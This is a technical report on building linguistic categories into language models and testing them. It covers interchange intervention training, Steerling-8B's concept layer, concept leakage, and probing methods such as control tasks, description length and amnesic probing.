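The network outputs "true" when v₁ + v₂ is above 1, which happens only when both inputs are true. The designer aligns v₁ with the first input's truth value and v₂ with the second's. With (false, true) as the base and (true, false) as the source, swapping v₁ gives the causal model "true" from the source and "true" from the base, so it outputs "true". The same swap gives the network 0.45 from the source and 0.5 from the base, which add up to only 0.95, so it outputs "false". The network gets all four ordinary inputs right but only 26 of the 32 possible swaps, or 81.25%.

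A single training update on one swap raised this to 100%. Afterwards v₁ was 0.5012x₁ + 0.05x₂, so it still contained a trace of the second input. The update made the trace harmless without removing it, because the loss depends only on outputs. The method therefore trains a model to use a category at a chosen place, but that place can still encode other things that the model ignores.

### One swap on a quantified sentence pair

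The language experiment uses MQNLI, an artificial dataset of sentence pairs with quantifiers such as "every" and "some". A model has to classify each pair by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral").

The causal model comes from natural logic, which works out how two sentences relate from the relations between their matching phrases. Unlike argument substitution, it keeps track of whether one phrase is narrower or broader than the other. The full model is a tree of such relations. Geiger and colleagues used a single node of it, the relation between the two verb phrases, including their objects but not any negation. The base below is their example, and the source is an added one:

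| | First sentence | Second sentence | First verb phrase is | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | every baker happily eats some stale bread | some angry baker does not eat some bread | narrower | contradiction |
| Source | no baker eats some bread | no baker happily eats some stale bread | broader | entailment |
| Base after the swap | unchanged | unchanged | broader | neutral |

The base sentences contradict each other because anyone who happily eats stale bread eats bread. After the swap, the causal model treats the first verb phrase as the broader one, as if the sentences were "every baker eats bread" and "some angry baker does not happily eat stale bread". Both could be true, but the first doesn't guarantee the second, so the label is "neutral". A network can't get this label by copying the one from either original pair, because the base was a contradiction and the source an entailment.

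The network was BERT, with 12 layers and 768 numbers in each hidden state. Geiger and colleagues aligned the relation with the state at the first sentence's verb and trained separate models for layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. In the example, the state at "eats" comes from the source, while the states at "stale" and "bread" come from the base. To output "neutral", the later layers have to use the relation in the verb's state instead of the evidence in the states around it.

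An earlier BERT had reached about 90% accuracy on MQNLI but represented the relation only partly. With swap training at layer 6 or later, label accuracy and interchange intervention accuracy were both close to 100%. Label accuracy was lower when the relation was aligned with the earliest layers, perhaps because BERT needs several layers to combine the two verb phrases at one word.

A comparison with data augmentation separates the effect of the location from the effect of extra examples. For the augmentation, Geiger and colleagues swapped the verb phrases in the text and labeled the new pairs with the same causal model. This also produced perfect label accuracy, so label accuracy alone doesn't show that fixing the location helps. But the augmented models had very low interchange intervention accuracy. They had learned to give the right answers without keeping the relation at the verb.

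This is a strong result for one inferential category in one kind of sentence. It depends on a causal model that specifies the correct answer after every swap. That is possible for sentences built from a template, but for most swaps between two news articles, nobody could write down the correct continuation.

### Blocks for size, colour and shape

Geiger and colleagues also assigned several categories to different parts of one vector. In ReaSCAN, a recurrent network receives a command about an object, such as a small yellow square, and outputs the actions that carry out the command in a grid world. The network's state at the noun has 75 numbers, which they divided into three blocks of 25, one each for size, colour and shape.

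They compared swaps with a more familiar approach, in which small classifiers predict each variable from the numbers aligned with it. The table gives the percentage of action sequences that were exactly right, averaged over three runs. The new colour combination is "yellow square" and the new size combination is "small cylinder", neither of which occurred in training.

| Training | New colour | New colour, after swaps | New size | New size, after swaps |
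|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.98 | 44.26 | 41.67 | 35.57 |
| Classifiers | 76.91 | 68.42 | 39.46 | 45.83 |
| Swaps | 74.12 | 70.63 | 65.65 | 65.18 |
| Classifiers and swaps | 80.37 | 70.73 | 74.84 | 75.34 |

Classifiers and swaps do about equally well on the new colour, given that scores varied by five or six points between runs. On the new size, classifiers alone don't improve on standard training, but swaps add 24 points. A classifier only requires the block to encode size, while a swap also requires the rest of the network to take size from that block, which may be why it helps more with a new combination. Neither method solves the harder tests. The combined method reaches 25.82% on action sequences longer than any in training.

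Geiger and colleagues found that performance depended substantially on which hidden states each variable was mapped to, and that the way they paired examples mattered too. The choice of swaps also mattered in an experiment with images of four handwritten digits in a grid, where some digits never appeared in certain positions during training. Swap training scored 93.93% on the withheld arrangements, but only 0.09% when each swap had to stay within one position. Standard training and classifiers both scored 0%. Moving the numbers that represent a digit to another position gives the network practice with the missing arrangements, and that practice could account for much of the gain. Data augmentation that moved the images themselves scored 90.90%.

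### After 2021

Later work has made the method easier to use and applied it in other fields. *pyvene* (2024) presents a software library that supports swap training, with a demonstration on the eighth layer of GPT-2. *CAuSE* (2025) uses the loss to help explain classifiers that take both images and text. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses it in predicting glucose levels for people with type 1 diabetes, and again notes that different alignments can give different results. None of these papers trains a language model on a causal model of grammar or inference.

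Two papers drop part of the original method. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) uses swaps to train a map from hidden states to features, so a feature's coordinates are learned rather than chosen. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026), a learner has to discover how its own parts function from the effects of interventions. The paper contrasts this with interchange intervention training, which requires a researcher to supply the causal model. For linguistic grounding, that requirement is an advantage, because the causal model is how a linguist's categories enter the network.

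### A layer of named concepts

A concept layer needs only labels, with no program to say what should happen after a swap. It comes from concept bottleneck models, which predict human-readable concepts from an input and then predict the answer from the concepts. In the notation of *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), these steps are

$$\hat{c}=g(x)\qquad \hat{y}=f(\hat{c})$$

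A bird classifier of this kind might first predict "webbed feet" and "flat bill" from a photograph, then use those two predictions to choose "duck".

The company Guide Labs built such a layer into Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters that it released in February 2026. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which means that it fills in masked tokens, several at a time, instead of always predicting the next one. It works through the text in blocks from left to right. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how the layer rewrites each final hidden state h before the model scores the vocabulary:

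$$\bar{h}=\sum_i k_iK_i+\sum_j u_jU_j+\varepsilon$$

Each known concept has a learned vector K_i and an activation k_i between 0 and 1. A small network computes the activation from h. Unknown concepts also have vectors U_j and activations u_j, but no labels. The residual ε is what remains of h after subtracting both sums.

The score for a token is the dot product of this vector with the token's row in the output matrix, so the score also splits into parts. If h is (3, 2) and the row for "cream" is (1, 0.5), the score is 3 + 1 = 4.

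| Part | Vector | Contribution to "cream" |
|---|---|---|
| Known: Dessert | (1.8, 0) | 1.8 |
| Known: Shopping | (0, 0.5) | 0.25 |
| Unknown concepts | (0.8, 0.8) | 1.2 |
| Residual | (0.4, 0.7) | 0.75 |
| Total | (3, 2) | 4 |

This decomposition is exact, as Guide Labs stresses, but only because the residual makes up the difference. The total would equal h even if the concept vectors were random. Whether the decomposition is informative depends on how training fills the table's rows.

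An earlier version, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual and passed only the two concept sums to the output. The unknown part could still carry almost anything the known concepts missed.

### What the losses do

Guide Labs trains the model with four losses, including the ordinary prediction loss, which applies to the rebuilt state. It also applies dropout to the residual, randomly setting it to zero, to keep the model from depending on it too heavily.

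The concept loss compares the known activations with labels. The labels apply to chunks of text of about 150 tokens (256 for mathematics and code), and a label says that a concept occurs somewhere in the chunk without saying where. The model's probability that a concept occurs is therefore

$$k^{\text{chunk}}=1-\prod_t(1-k_t)$$

If "Dessert" has activations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 at three tokens, the chunk's probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.919. One strong activation at any token is enough to make the chunk's probability high.

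The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to match what is left of h after subtracting the vectors of the correct known concepts, which shrinks the residual. The independence loss penalises linear correlation between the known and unknown sums, to discourage them from duplicating each other. Guide Labs argues that linear independence is the right target because the contributions add up, but two uncorrelated quantities can still share information. For example, suppose a known activation is 0, 0.5 or 1 with equal probability, and an unknown activation is 1 when the known one is 0 or 1, and 0 when it is 0.5. Their correlation is zero, but the known activation completely determines the unknown one.

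### Guide Labs' own evaluation

All the published results for Steerling-8B come from the company. It reports that the model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. It also trained matched smaller models with and without the layer and concluded that the layer worsens performance slightly, by an amount that doesn't grow with scale. Fits to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the measured loss was 2.72.

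The main measure of interpretability is the share of a token's score that comes from concepts rather than the residual. It uses absolute values so that positive and negative parts don't cancel. In the "cream" example, the share is 3.25 out of 4, or 81%. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives a share of over 84%, and the company's longer paper gives 87.6%. According to the announcement, deleting the residual has only a small effect on several benchmarks.

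However, these figures count known and unknown concepts together. In the example, the named concepts supply only 51% of the score. A model could reach 87.6% even if most of its predictions came from unnamed vectors, so the figure is evidence that the residual is small, but not that the model relies on labelled categories.

Guide Labs reports that the model detects known concepts with an AUC of 96.2%, where AUC is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher score than one without it. A language model also rated how well the tokens each concept promotes most strongly match the concept's name, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5. The training labels are automatic and imperfect. On held-out text, a language model rated the relevance of labels from Guide Labs' annotator at an average of 2.94 out of 5.

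A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that this kind of training could make a model look interpretable when the named concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The architecture partly addresses this objection, because a known concept's vector is added into the state that produces the score, so changing its activation while holding the other parts fixed changes the score. But the arithmetic does not guarantee that the unit called "Dessert" carries only information about desserts.

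### Almost all topics

Steerling-8B has 33,732 labelled concepts, but they are not linguistic categories in the sense of this report. Guide Labs divides them as follows:

| Group | Number of labels |
|---|---|
| Content | about 33,606 |
| Tone | about 80 |
| References to demographic groups | 38 |
| Relevance to alignment | 8 |

Content makes up 99.6% of the total, and none of the four groups is for grammar or inference. The content labels came from descriptions that a language model wrote for 44 million chunks of text. Guide Labs grouped similar descriptions, discarded incoherent groups, named the rest and merged near-duplicates. When the company sorted the concepts using the Library of Congress Classification, 38% fell under science, 15% each under technology and social science, and 8% under medicine. A concept in the "language and literature" class would normally mark a text about language,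 such as an article on noun phrases, rather than each noun phrase in a recipe.

The exact number of grammatical or inferential labels is uncertain, because a few could be among the content concepts. The descriptions of mathematical texts, for instance, included proof techniques, and one of Guide Labs' examples lists "Second-Person Address" beside "Risk and Danger" among the concepts behind an answer about investing. The clearest cases are among the roughly 100,000 unknown concepts. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one that covers words for "you" in six languages and another for British spelling. The company found these after training by reading off the tokens that each vector promotes most strongly. They are therefore post-hoc discoveries, although the model was built to avoid post-hoc interpretation, and no designer chose their places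 in it.

Replacing the topics with parts of speech or semantic roles would require labels on individual words or phrases, as in the corpora used for the tree models. Nearly every 150-token chunk contains a noun, a verb and an agent, so a chunk-level label such as "contains a noun" would almost always be true. A unit could then achieve a low concept loss by always staying on.

Steerling-8B has hardly any units named for grammar, but it still has to score "require" against "requires". It computes both scores from the same three sources, so information about number has to reach the output through unknown concepts, the residual, or a unit whose name is unrelated to number.

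### Concept leakage

Researchers use the term "concept leakage" when a labelled unit carries information that its name doesn't cover, and also when information bypasses the labelled units, as in Steerling-8B's residual. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" unit that also carries information about gender. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a classifier improves its prediction of "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". The unit can still predict its own concept accurately, so a good concept detection score doesn't rule out leakage.

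Leakage happens easily when activations are continuous. Suppose the "Dessert" unit has an activation of 0.91 before singular verbs and 0.93 before plural ones. Anyone inspecting the model would read both values as "Dessert is present", but later computation could use the difference to choose the verb form.

The measure used in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) compares a predicted concept with its true value. There is leakage if

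$$I(\hat{C};Y)>I(C;Y)$$

where I is mutual information, Y is the thing to predict, C is the true label for the concept and Ĉ is the model's activation. If singular and plural verbs are equally common and unrelated to desserts, the true label carries 0 bits about the verb form. The activation carries 1 bit, so all of it is leakage.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports the average excess for four image classifiers. It was 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck and 0.098 for a version that gives each concept a vector instead of a single number, which fits the idea that more room allows more leakage. An energy-based design scored only 0.002 because it predicted the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so a low leakage score can mean that a model hardly uses its concepts.

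Other researchers use accuracy to measure leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor given only the true concepts. If the true concepts allow at most 80% accuracy and the model reaches 86%, the leakage is six percentage points. This measure doesn't work for a model with a deliberate side channel, which can legitimately exceed the limit. Steerling-8B has two such channels, the unknown concepts and the residual. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* instead compares two classifiers. One receives the true values of the concepts least related to the answer, and the other receives the model's predicted values for the same concepts. If the second classifier does better, the predictions contain information that the true values don't.

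Estimating information is harder in long vectors than in these examples. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested an information-based measure mainly on synthetic data, where they could control how much information leaked. They found that the measure's stability depended on the classifier they used for the estimate.

Leakage also undermines editing. Setting "Dessert" to exactly 1 erases the difference between 0.91 and 0.93, so the verb form may change along with the topic. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to round each activation to 0 or 1 before using it. Guide Labs instead replaces the predicted known concepts with the correct ones during training, so that the output can't rely on extra information in the activations. It does this at every step at first and less often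 later, when extra information can again help the prediction.

*In Defense of Information Leakage* notes that restricting a model to its concepts alone can make its predictions substantially worse, because the concepts leave out much of what the task requires. A language model whose only concepts were topics, for example, could hardly produce a grammatical sentence.

None of Guide Labs' four interpretability metrics measures how much information a known unit carries beyond the concept it is named after. One could test this by swapping only the "Dessert" activations between two chunks that both concern desserts, while holding the unknown concepts and the residual fixed. Some change in the probability of "cake" would be reasonable, since one text may be more about desserts than the other. But if the more probable verb form changed from "require" to "requires", the unit would also be carrying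 information about grammatical number.

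## What a probe shows about a category

Researchers who claim that a model encodes a category usually cite the accuracy of a probe trained on the model's hidden states. Probes often score well, but researchers disagree about what a good score means. This matters for models with built-in categories, because their designers often present high classification scores as evidence that the design worked.

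### Training and scoring a probe

To probe BERT for parts of speech, a researcher runs it on sentences that people have already tagged and records the hidden state h at each word. BERT's own parameters stay fixed. The simplest probe is linear:

$$p(\text{tag}\mid h)=\text{softmax}(Wh+b)$$

With 17 tags and 768 numbers per state, W has 13,056 entries and b has 17. Training adjusts these values to raise the probability of the correct tags. The probe's score is its accuracy on sentences left out of training. A nonlinear probe has extra layers between h and the tag, so it can find categories that a flat boundary can't separate.

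A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline, because if 30% of the words are nouns, a probe that always predicts "noun" scores 30%. Zhang and McCoy trained linear probes to name the subject, verb and object from a single vector for sentences like "the actor will see the chef". With 77 occupations and five verbs to choose from, random guessing would be right about 1.3% of the time for the nouns and 20% for the verb. They trained one probe for each of the three parts in each of three embedding models. Eight of the nine were almost perfect, and the other, the object probe for ModernBERT, still did well. Any occupation can be the subject or the object in these sentences, so a probe that detected only which occupations were present couldn't tell the subject from the object.

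However, scores for different categories aren't comparable. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) probed the speech model wav2vec2 for speaker identity and for the speech sound at each moment. At the best layer for each, the probes scored 94.5% for speakers and 70.3% for sounds. This doesn't show that speakers matter more to the representation, because the tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of possible answers.

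A probe's result also depends on which word it is applied to. In a model that works from left to right, the state at the first word can't depend on later words. "Animals" might begin "animals require oxygen" or "animals are eaten by lions", so a probe at that word can't reliably identify its role. BERT doesn't have this limitation because it processes whole sentences.

### Control tasks and selectivity

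A powerful probe can learn to tag words by itself, using the hidden state only to identify the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs. "Animals" might always be 7 and "require" always 3. These labels follow no linguistic pattern, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

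$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real labels}-\text{accuracy on the random labels}$$

Suppose a linear probe scores 95% on parts of speech and 65% on the random labels, while a nonlinear probe scores 96% and 90%. The nonlinear probe is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity is 6 points, compared with 30 for the linear probe. It can memorise words so well that its 96% is weak evidence of how the model represents parts of speech.

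Selectivity can reverse the ranking of two layers by accuracy. Hewitt and Liang used the same probe to predict parts of speech from ELMo's first two layers, and got 97.2% accuracy on the first and 96.6% on the second. But every probe they tried was more selective on the second layer. They suggest that the first layer makes word identity easier to recover, and that probes use it to guess the tag. A probe on random representations was about as accurate as one on the second layer, but far less selective. Based on accuracy alone, the second layer would have seemed to encode nothing about parts of speech beyond what random representations provide.

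In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object that selectivity penalises probes for memorising, although knowing a language includes memorising its words. They also argue that the random task is unlike language because it gives each word only one label, whereas "love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love music". A lookup table with no trained parameters would solve the random task as well as any model could.

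Researchers have used probes' errors to argue both for and against complex probes. Hewitt and Liang found that their nonlinear probe often mislabelled words ending in -s as plural proper nouns, and took this as a sign that less selective probes can misrepresent what a model has learned. Pimentel and colleagues reply that more complex probes make fewer mistakes overall, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train.

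The probe for a linguistically grounded model should test what the designer claims. If the designer claims that a category has its own direction, the probe should be linear, because the claim is about the shape of the representation and a linear probe tests that shape. If the design reserves 25 coordinates for ARG0, the probe should receive only those 25. A large network given the whole state could recover ARG0 even if the design had failed.

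### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues have a more fundamental objection, which is that a probe can't discover whether information about a category is present, because the answer is known beforehand. Let S be a sentence, T the category of a word in it, and I the mutual information between two variables. Processing a variable can't add information about T, so BERT's states contain no more of it than the sentence does. If every sentence produces different states, one could in principle also work backwards from the states to the sentence. Applying the rule in both directions gives

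$$I(T;S)\ \ge\ I(T;\text{BERT}(S))\ \ge\ I\big(T;\text{BERT}^{-1}(\text{BERT}(S))\big)=I(T;S)$$

The two ends are equal, so everything between them is equal too. BERT's states therefore contain exactly as much information about parts of speech or semantic roles as the original words do.

The assumption that no two sentences share the same states is mild. Pimentel and colleagues point out that even vectors drawn at random from a bell curve would almost certainly all differ. Suppose we gave every English sentence a random vector. The vector for "animals require oxygen" would identify the sentence, and therefore its agent, but only for someone with a list of every sentence and its vector. Measured by mutual information, these random vectors would still be as informative about the agent as BERT's.

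The argument doesn't cover every design in this field. The role-based autoencoder draws each sentence's 32-number vector at random from a distribution, so two sentences can produce the same vector and information can be lost. Rounding a concept's activation to 0 or 1 can also destroy information. For such models, it makes sense to ask whether a category is still present.

For ordinary models, the useful question is how easily a probe can extract the category. Pimentel and colleagues recommend defining ease of extraction more rigorously, and note that the number of layers in a probe is too crude a measure. They cite Voita and Titov, who proposed, also in 2020, that a better representation makes its probe easier to learn. Voita and Titov measure this by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states.

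One way to calculate it is to send the labels in blocks. The first block has no trained probe to help, so with K categories each label costs log₂K bits. The receiver trains a probe on that block and uses its predictions to decode the next, then retrains on everything received so far. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂p bits, so good predictions make labels cheap. If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S, the total is

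$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where θᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples and y stands for the labels.

Suppose 1,000 words, each either an agent or a patient, are divided into blocks ending at words 100, 500 and 1,000. In model A, a probe trained on the first 100 words gives the correct role a probability of 0.9. In model B, the probe is still at chance after 100 words and reaches 0.9 only after 500.

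| Block | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Words 1–100 | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Words 101–500 | 61 bits | 400 bits |
| Words 501–1,000 | 76 bits | 76 bits |
| Total | 237 bits | 576 bits |

Without a probe, encoding the labels would take 1,000 bits. The final probes are equally accurate, so comparing their accuracy would show no difference between the models. Model A has the shorter description length because its roles are easier to learn from a few examples. This is close to what a designer wants from a separated category, and description length can be used to compare a designed model with an ordinary one even when both reach nearly 100% accuracy.

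### Words that stand in for categories

A probe that predicts a category accurately may be detecting something else. Suppose that in some corpus 90% of ARG0 phrases are "animals", "birds" or "humans", and that these words rarely have any other role. A probe could score well by recognising those three nouns. ARG0 would then be recoverable only because the hidden states encode the nouns.

Pimentel and colleagues measured how much of a category the word alone accounts for. They trained probes on multilingual BERT and on fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. The table shows the remaining uncertainty about the label, in bits, for three of their eleven languages.

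| Language | Category | No information | Word alone (fastText) | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Part of speech | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Korean | Part of speech | 3.04 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Turkish | Part of speech | 3.03 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| English | Dependency label | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Korean | Dependency label | 4.17 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Turkish | Dependency label | 3.95 | 1.17 | 1.12 |

Part of speech is a poor test of whether a model represents context. In English, knowing the word alone removes 3.22 of the 3.61 bits of uncertainty about part of speech, and BERT removes only another 0.16. BERT improved on fastText for parts of speech in five of the eleven languages tested. It did better on dependency labels in all eleven, but its largest advantage, in English, was about 12% of the total uncertainty.

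The Turkish part-of-speech result would be impossible if the figures measured information exactly. BERT's states identify the word, so they can't leave more uncertainty about its part of speech than the word itself does. Pimentel and colleagues explain that their probes had too little data to learn the best mapping. In practice, their estimates therefore also depend on how easy the category is to extract.

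Other researchers build the control into the probe. In conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2021, the probe gets the word's identity as well as the hidden state. If it predicts better with both than with the word's identity alone, the hidden state must provide information that the word's identity doesn't.

### Reconstructing hidden states from categories

Shen and colleagues reverse the direction of prediction. Their encoding probe starts from known features, such as a word's part of speech, and predicts the numbers in the hidden state. They then remove a group of features, train the probe again and measure how much worse the reconstruction becomes. The measure is unexplained variance:

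$$UV=\frac{\text{squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{total squared variation of the states}}$$

In the toy model from the opening section, the four nouns have the states (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first coordinate reflects both role and animacy, and the second reflects grammatical number. Role, animacy and grammatical number together reconstruct the states perfectly, so UV is 0. Without grammatical number, the second coordinate is unpredictable and UV rises to 0.5. Removing either role or animacy alone changes nothing, because the other supplies the same values, but removing both raises UV to 0.5. With the encoding probe, role therefore gets no credit for what animacy explains, but when two features always occur together, the probe can't show which one the model represents.

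Shen and colleagues applied the method to BERT using about 180,000 tokens from audiobook transcripts. Their lexical features were fastText vectors, and their syntactic features included part of speech, dependency label and depth in the parse tree. Removing either set of features always raised the error, and removing the lexical features raised it more. They conclude that word identity alone doesn't explain why probes can recover syntax from BERT.

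That conclusion is reasonable, but the syntactic group also contains the word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length. BERT receives position as part of its input, so some of the contribution attributed to syntax could come from position rather than grammar. Separate results for position and for grammatical labels would resolve this. Shen and colleagues caution that the size of a feature group affects its measured contribution, so the ranking of lexical over syntactic features is tentative. They also note that a linear reconstruction can miss nonlinear relationships, and that the method finds associations without showing what the model uses.

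### What ordinary models encode

Despite these problems, there is substantial evidence that language models encode syntax without any special design. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles that appeared by the end of July 2025. Of the 147 that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. Graichen et al. acknowledge that journals and conferences tend to favour positive results, so the true rate could be lower. The evidence is also narrow. BERT accounts for 30% of all the results in the review, or 58% with its variants, and 69% of the articles cover only English.

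Researchers have also tried to find where in a model each category appears. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported that BERT's layers follow the order of steps in older language software: parts of speech, parsing, named entities, semantic roles, and finally coreference (working out what words like "it" refer to). If this order were reliable, a designer would know which layer to choose for semantic roles.

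Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, examined the same claim with a probe that also accounted for token positions, training rounds and random starting points. They found stronger regularities than the one for layer depth and concluded that depth may not be the best way to explain BERT. Across the 56 studies in Graichen and colleagues' review that report a location, probes most often did best in the middle layers, though the studies typically describe syntax as stronger in those layers, not confined to them. Newer models don't show a clean sequence either. In models up to the size of Qwen2.5-7B, linear probes can recover inflection, such as plural or past tense, throughout the layers, while word identity gets harder to recover with depth.

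A successful probe also doesn't predict how well a model handles a construction. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian et al., 2025) reports that syntax probes fail to explain performance on targeted tests of syntax. Similarly, in the review, the median model scores above 85% on every kind of agreement in BLiMP but below 75% on islands and on what words like "herself" can refer to, yet the share of probing studies that report success hardly varies between phenomena. This comparison is coarse, since each study counts only as a success, a failure or a mixed result, but it doesn't support the idea that probes succeed only where a model has mastered the grammar.

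Probability can confound probes for grammaticality, the subject of *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026). Grammaticality applies to a whole sentence and tends to go along with high probability, so a probe trained to distinguish ordinary sentences from scrambled ones might only detect that a sentence is unlikely. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but improbable, while "animals requires oxygen" is ungrammatical but made of words that often occur together. A fair test would include many such sentences, chosen so that the ungrammatical ones are often the more probable.

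### Labels that were already in the training

The models discussed so far learned from text alone, and only the probe used the labels. In many linguistically grounded designs, however, the model also trains on the labels. For example, the loss of Zhang and colleagues' rule-based autoencoder includes a linear classifier for the rule. A new linear probe for the same rule on the same latent vector would repeat part of the training objective, so a high score would mainly confirm that training worked.

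That is still worth checking, because training can fail, as it did when the classifier's weight was too low. Accuracy on new examples also shows that the encoder hasn't simply memorised its training sentences. But neither result shows that a category borrowed from linguistics organises the model better than another set of labels would.

Probing for a category is most circular when the category labels are in the model's input at test time, as with rule names and the labels on closing brackets. When the labels are used only in the training loss, the model has to infer the categories in a new sentence, so the probe does test generalisation. When the design restricts attention using an unlabelled tree, a probe for noun phrases tests for a category that training never specified.

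Shen and colleagues' speech experiment shows how training on a label can change a representation. They trained one copy of wav2vec2 to identify speakers and, as expected, probes recovered the speaker more accurately from its later layers. The encoding probe also showed that, in the top four of the 12 layers, speaker identity accounted for almost all the variance that the features explained. Removing the phonetic features barely changed the reconstruction, although an ordinary probe could still recover speech sounds from those layers with some success.

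A designer who trains a model to separate semantic roles should check for the same side effect. If ARG0 becomes easy to decode because it has displaced tense and number, the model may be worse for most purposes even though its role probe scores higher. The speaker model was trained only on its labels, with no text prediction to preserve other information, so a language model that is also trained to predict words would probably lose less of that information.

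### Fairer tests

A researcher can make the test harder by choosing some nouns, removing every labelled example of them from both the model's training data and the probe's, and testing the probe only on those nouns. A probe that relies on a lookup table can then do no better than guess the most common label. This controls for memorisation without limiting the probe's size, which should satisfy both sides of the argument over selectivity.

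However, a probe can sometimes label a new word correctly just because it resembles words the probe was trained on. If "penguins" has a vector similar to that of "birds", a probe can label it as an agent because it resembles other agents. Invented words remove most of this help. According to Graichen and colleagues, models often do worse on agreement and similar phenomena with rare or invented words, which suggests that their command of grammar depends partly on familiar vocabulary.

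Testing a probe on constructions absent from its training data addresses another weakness. In sentences like "animals require oxygen", the agent is a living creature, the first noun and the grammatical subject. A probe trained on such sentences could rely on any of these properties. The table shows the prediction each property would lead to in sentences where the three don't coincide.

| Noun and sentence | Correct role | Living creature? | First noun? | Subject? |
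|---|---|---|---|---|
| "birds" in "lions eat birds" | patient | agent | patient | patient |
| "birds" in "for survival, birds require oxygen" | agent | agent | patient | agent |
| "oxygen" in "oxygen is required by animals" | patient | patient | agent | agent |
| "birds" in "birds are eaten by lions" | patient | agent | agent | agent |
| "fire" in "plants are destroyed by fire" | agent | patient | patient | patient |

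The last two sentences are the most useful, since all three shortcuts give the wrong answer on them. If a role-based model had no passives among its labelled sentences, and a probe trained on active sentences still got these two right, we would have good evidence that the model represents roles. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might represent roles in passive sentences along a different direction. A second probe trained on passives could reveal this.

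Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to a model's output in their test with new variables. A probe for "differentiation" might have scored perfectly even on the problems the autoencoder got wrong, because every input contained the rule's name.

Researchers can also probe for categories that were not labelled in training. Suppose a model is trained with labels for ARG0 and ARG1 but not for purpose phrases, such as "for survival". If purpose also becomes easier to extract than in a matched model trained without role labels, the training has had an effect beyond the labels it used. An improvement in only ARG0 and ARG1 would give no evidence that the model represents semantic roles as a system. Description length suits this comparison better than accuracy because a probe for purpose may already be accurate on an ordinary model.

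A control task can also be applied to the whole model. A designer could train a second copy with the same loss but give each noun a random "role", then probe each copy for the labels it was trained on. If the random labels were equally easy to recover from unseen sentences, high accuracy would reflect the strength of the supervision. Sartran and colleagues ran a similar control on behaviour in their experiment with wrong trees. For probes, it is more revealing to compare the copies on the unseen words and passives, because real semantic roles should give a model something to generalise from, while random labels do not.

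## Whether the model uses the category

A category can be easy to read from a model's hidden states and still have no effect on the output. In the toy model from the opening section, a probe could recover role from x every time, but the verb depended only on y. Real models can contain such unused information for ordinary reasons. The vector for "animals" identifies the word, so it also identifies whatever usually goes with that word, whether or not later layers use it. Because each layer adds to the hidden state, a category the model used in layer 4 may also still be readable in layer 12, when it no longer matters.

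Researchers test for use by either removing the category inside the model or switching it to another value.

### Removing a category by projection

Suppose a linear probe finds a category along the direction w. Projection removes the part of a hidden state that lies along w, by the same calculation as in Nandi and colleagues' tree regularization. If the state is (3, 4) and w is the first axis, (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). That probe then gives the same output for every state. Another probe might still find the category along a different direction. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore trains a new probe on what remains, removes its direction too, and repeats until a new probe is no more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

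Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to remove categories from BERT's last layer, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Since any removal does some damage, they also removed the same number of randomly chosen directions as a control. For the results in the table, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal is about 94%.

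| Category | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, category removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
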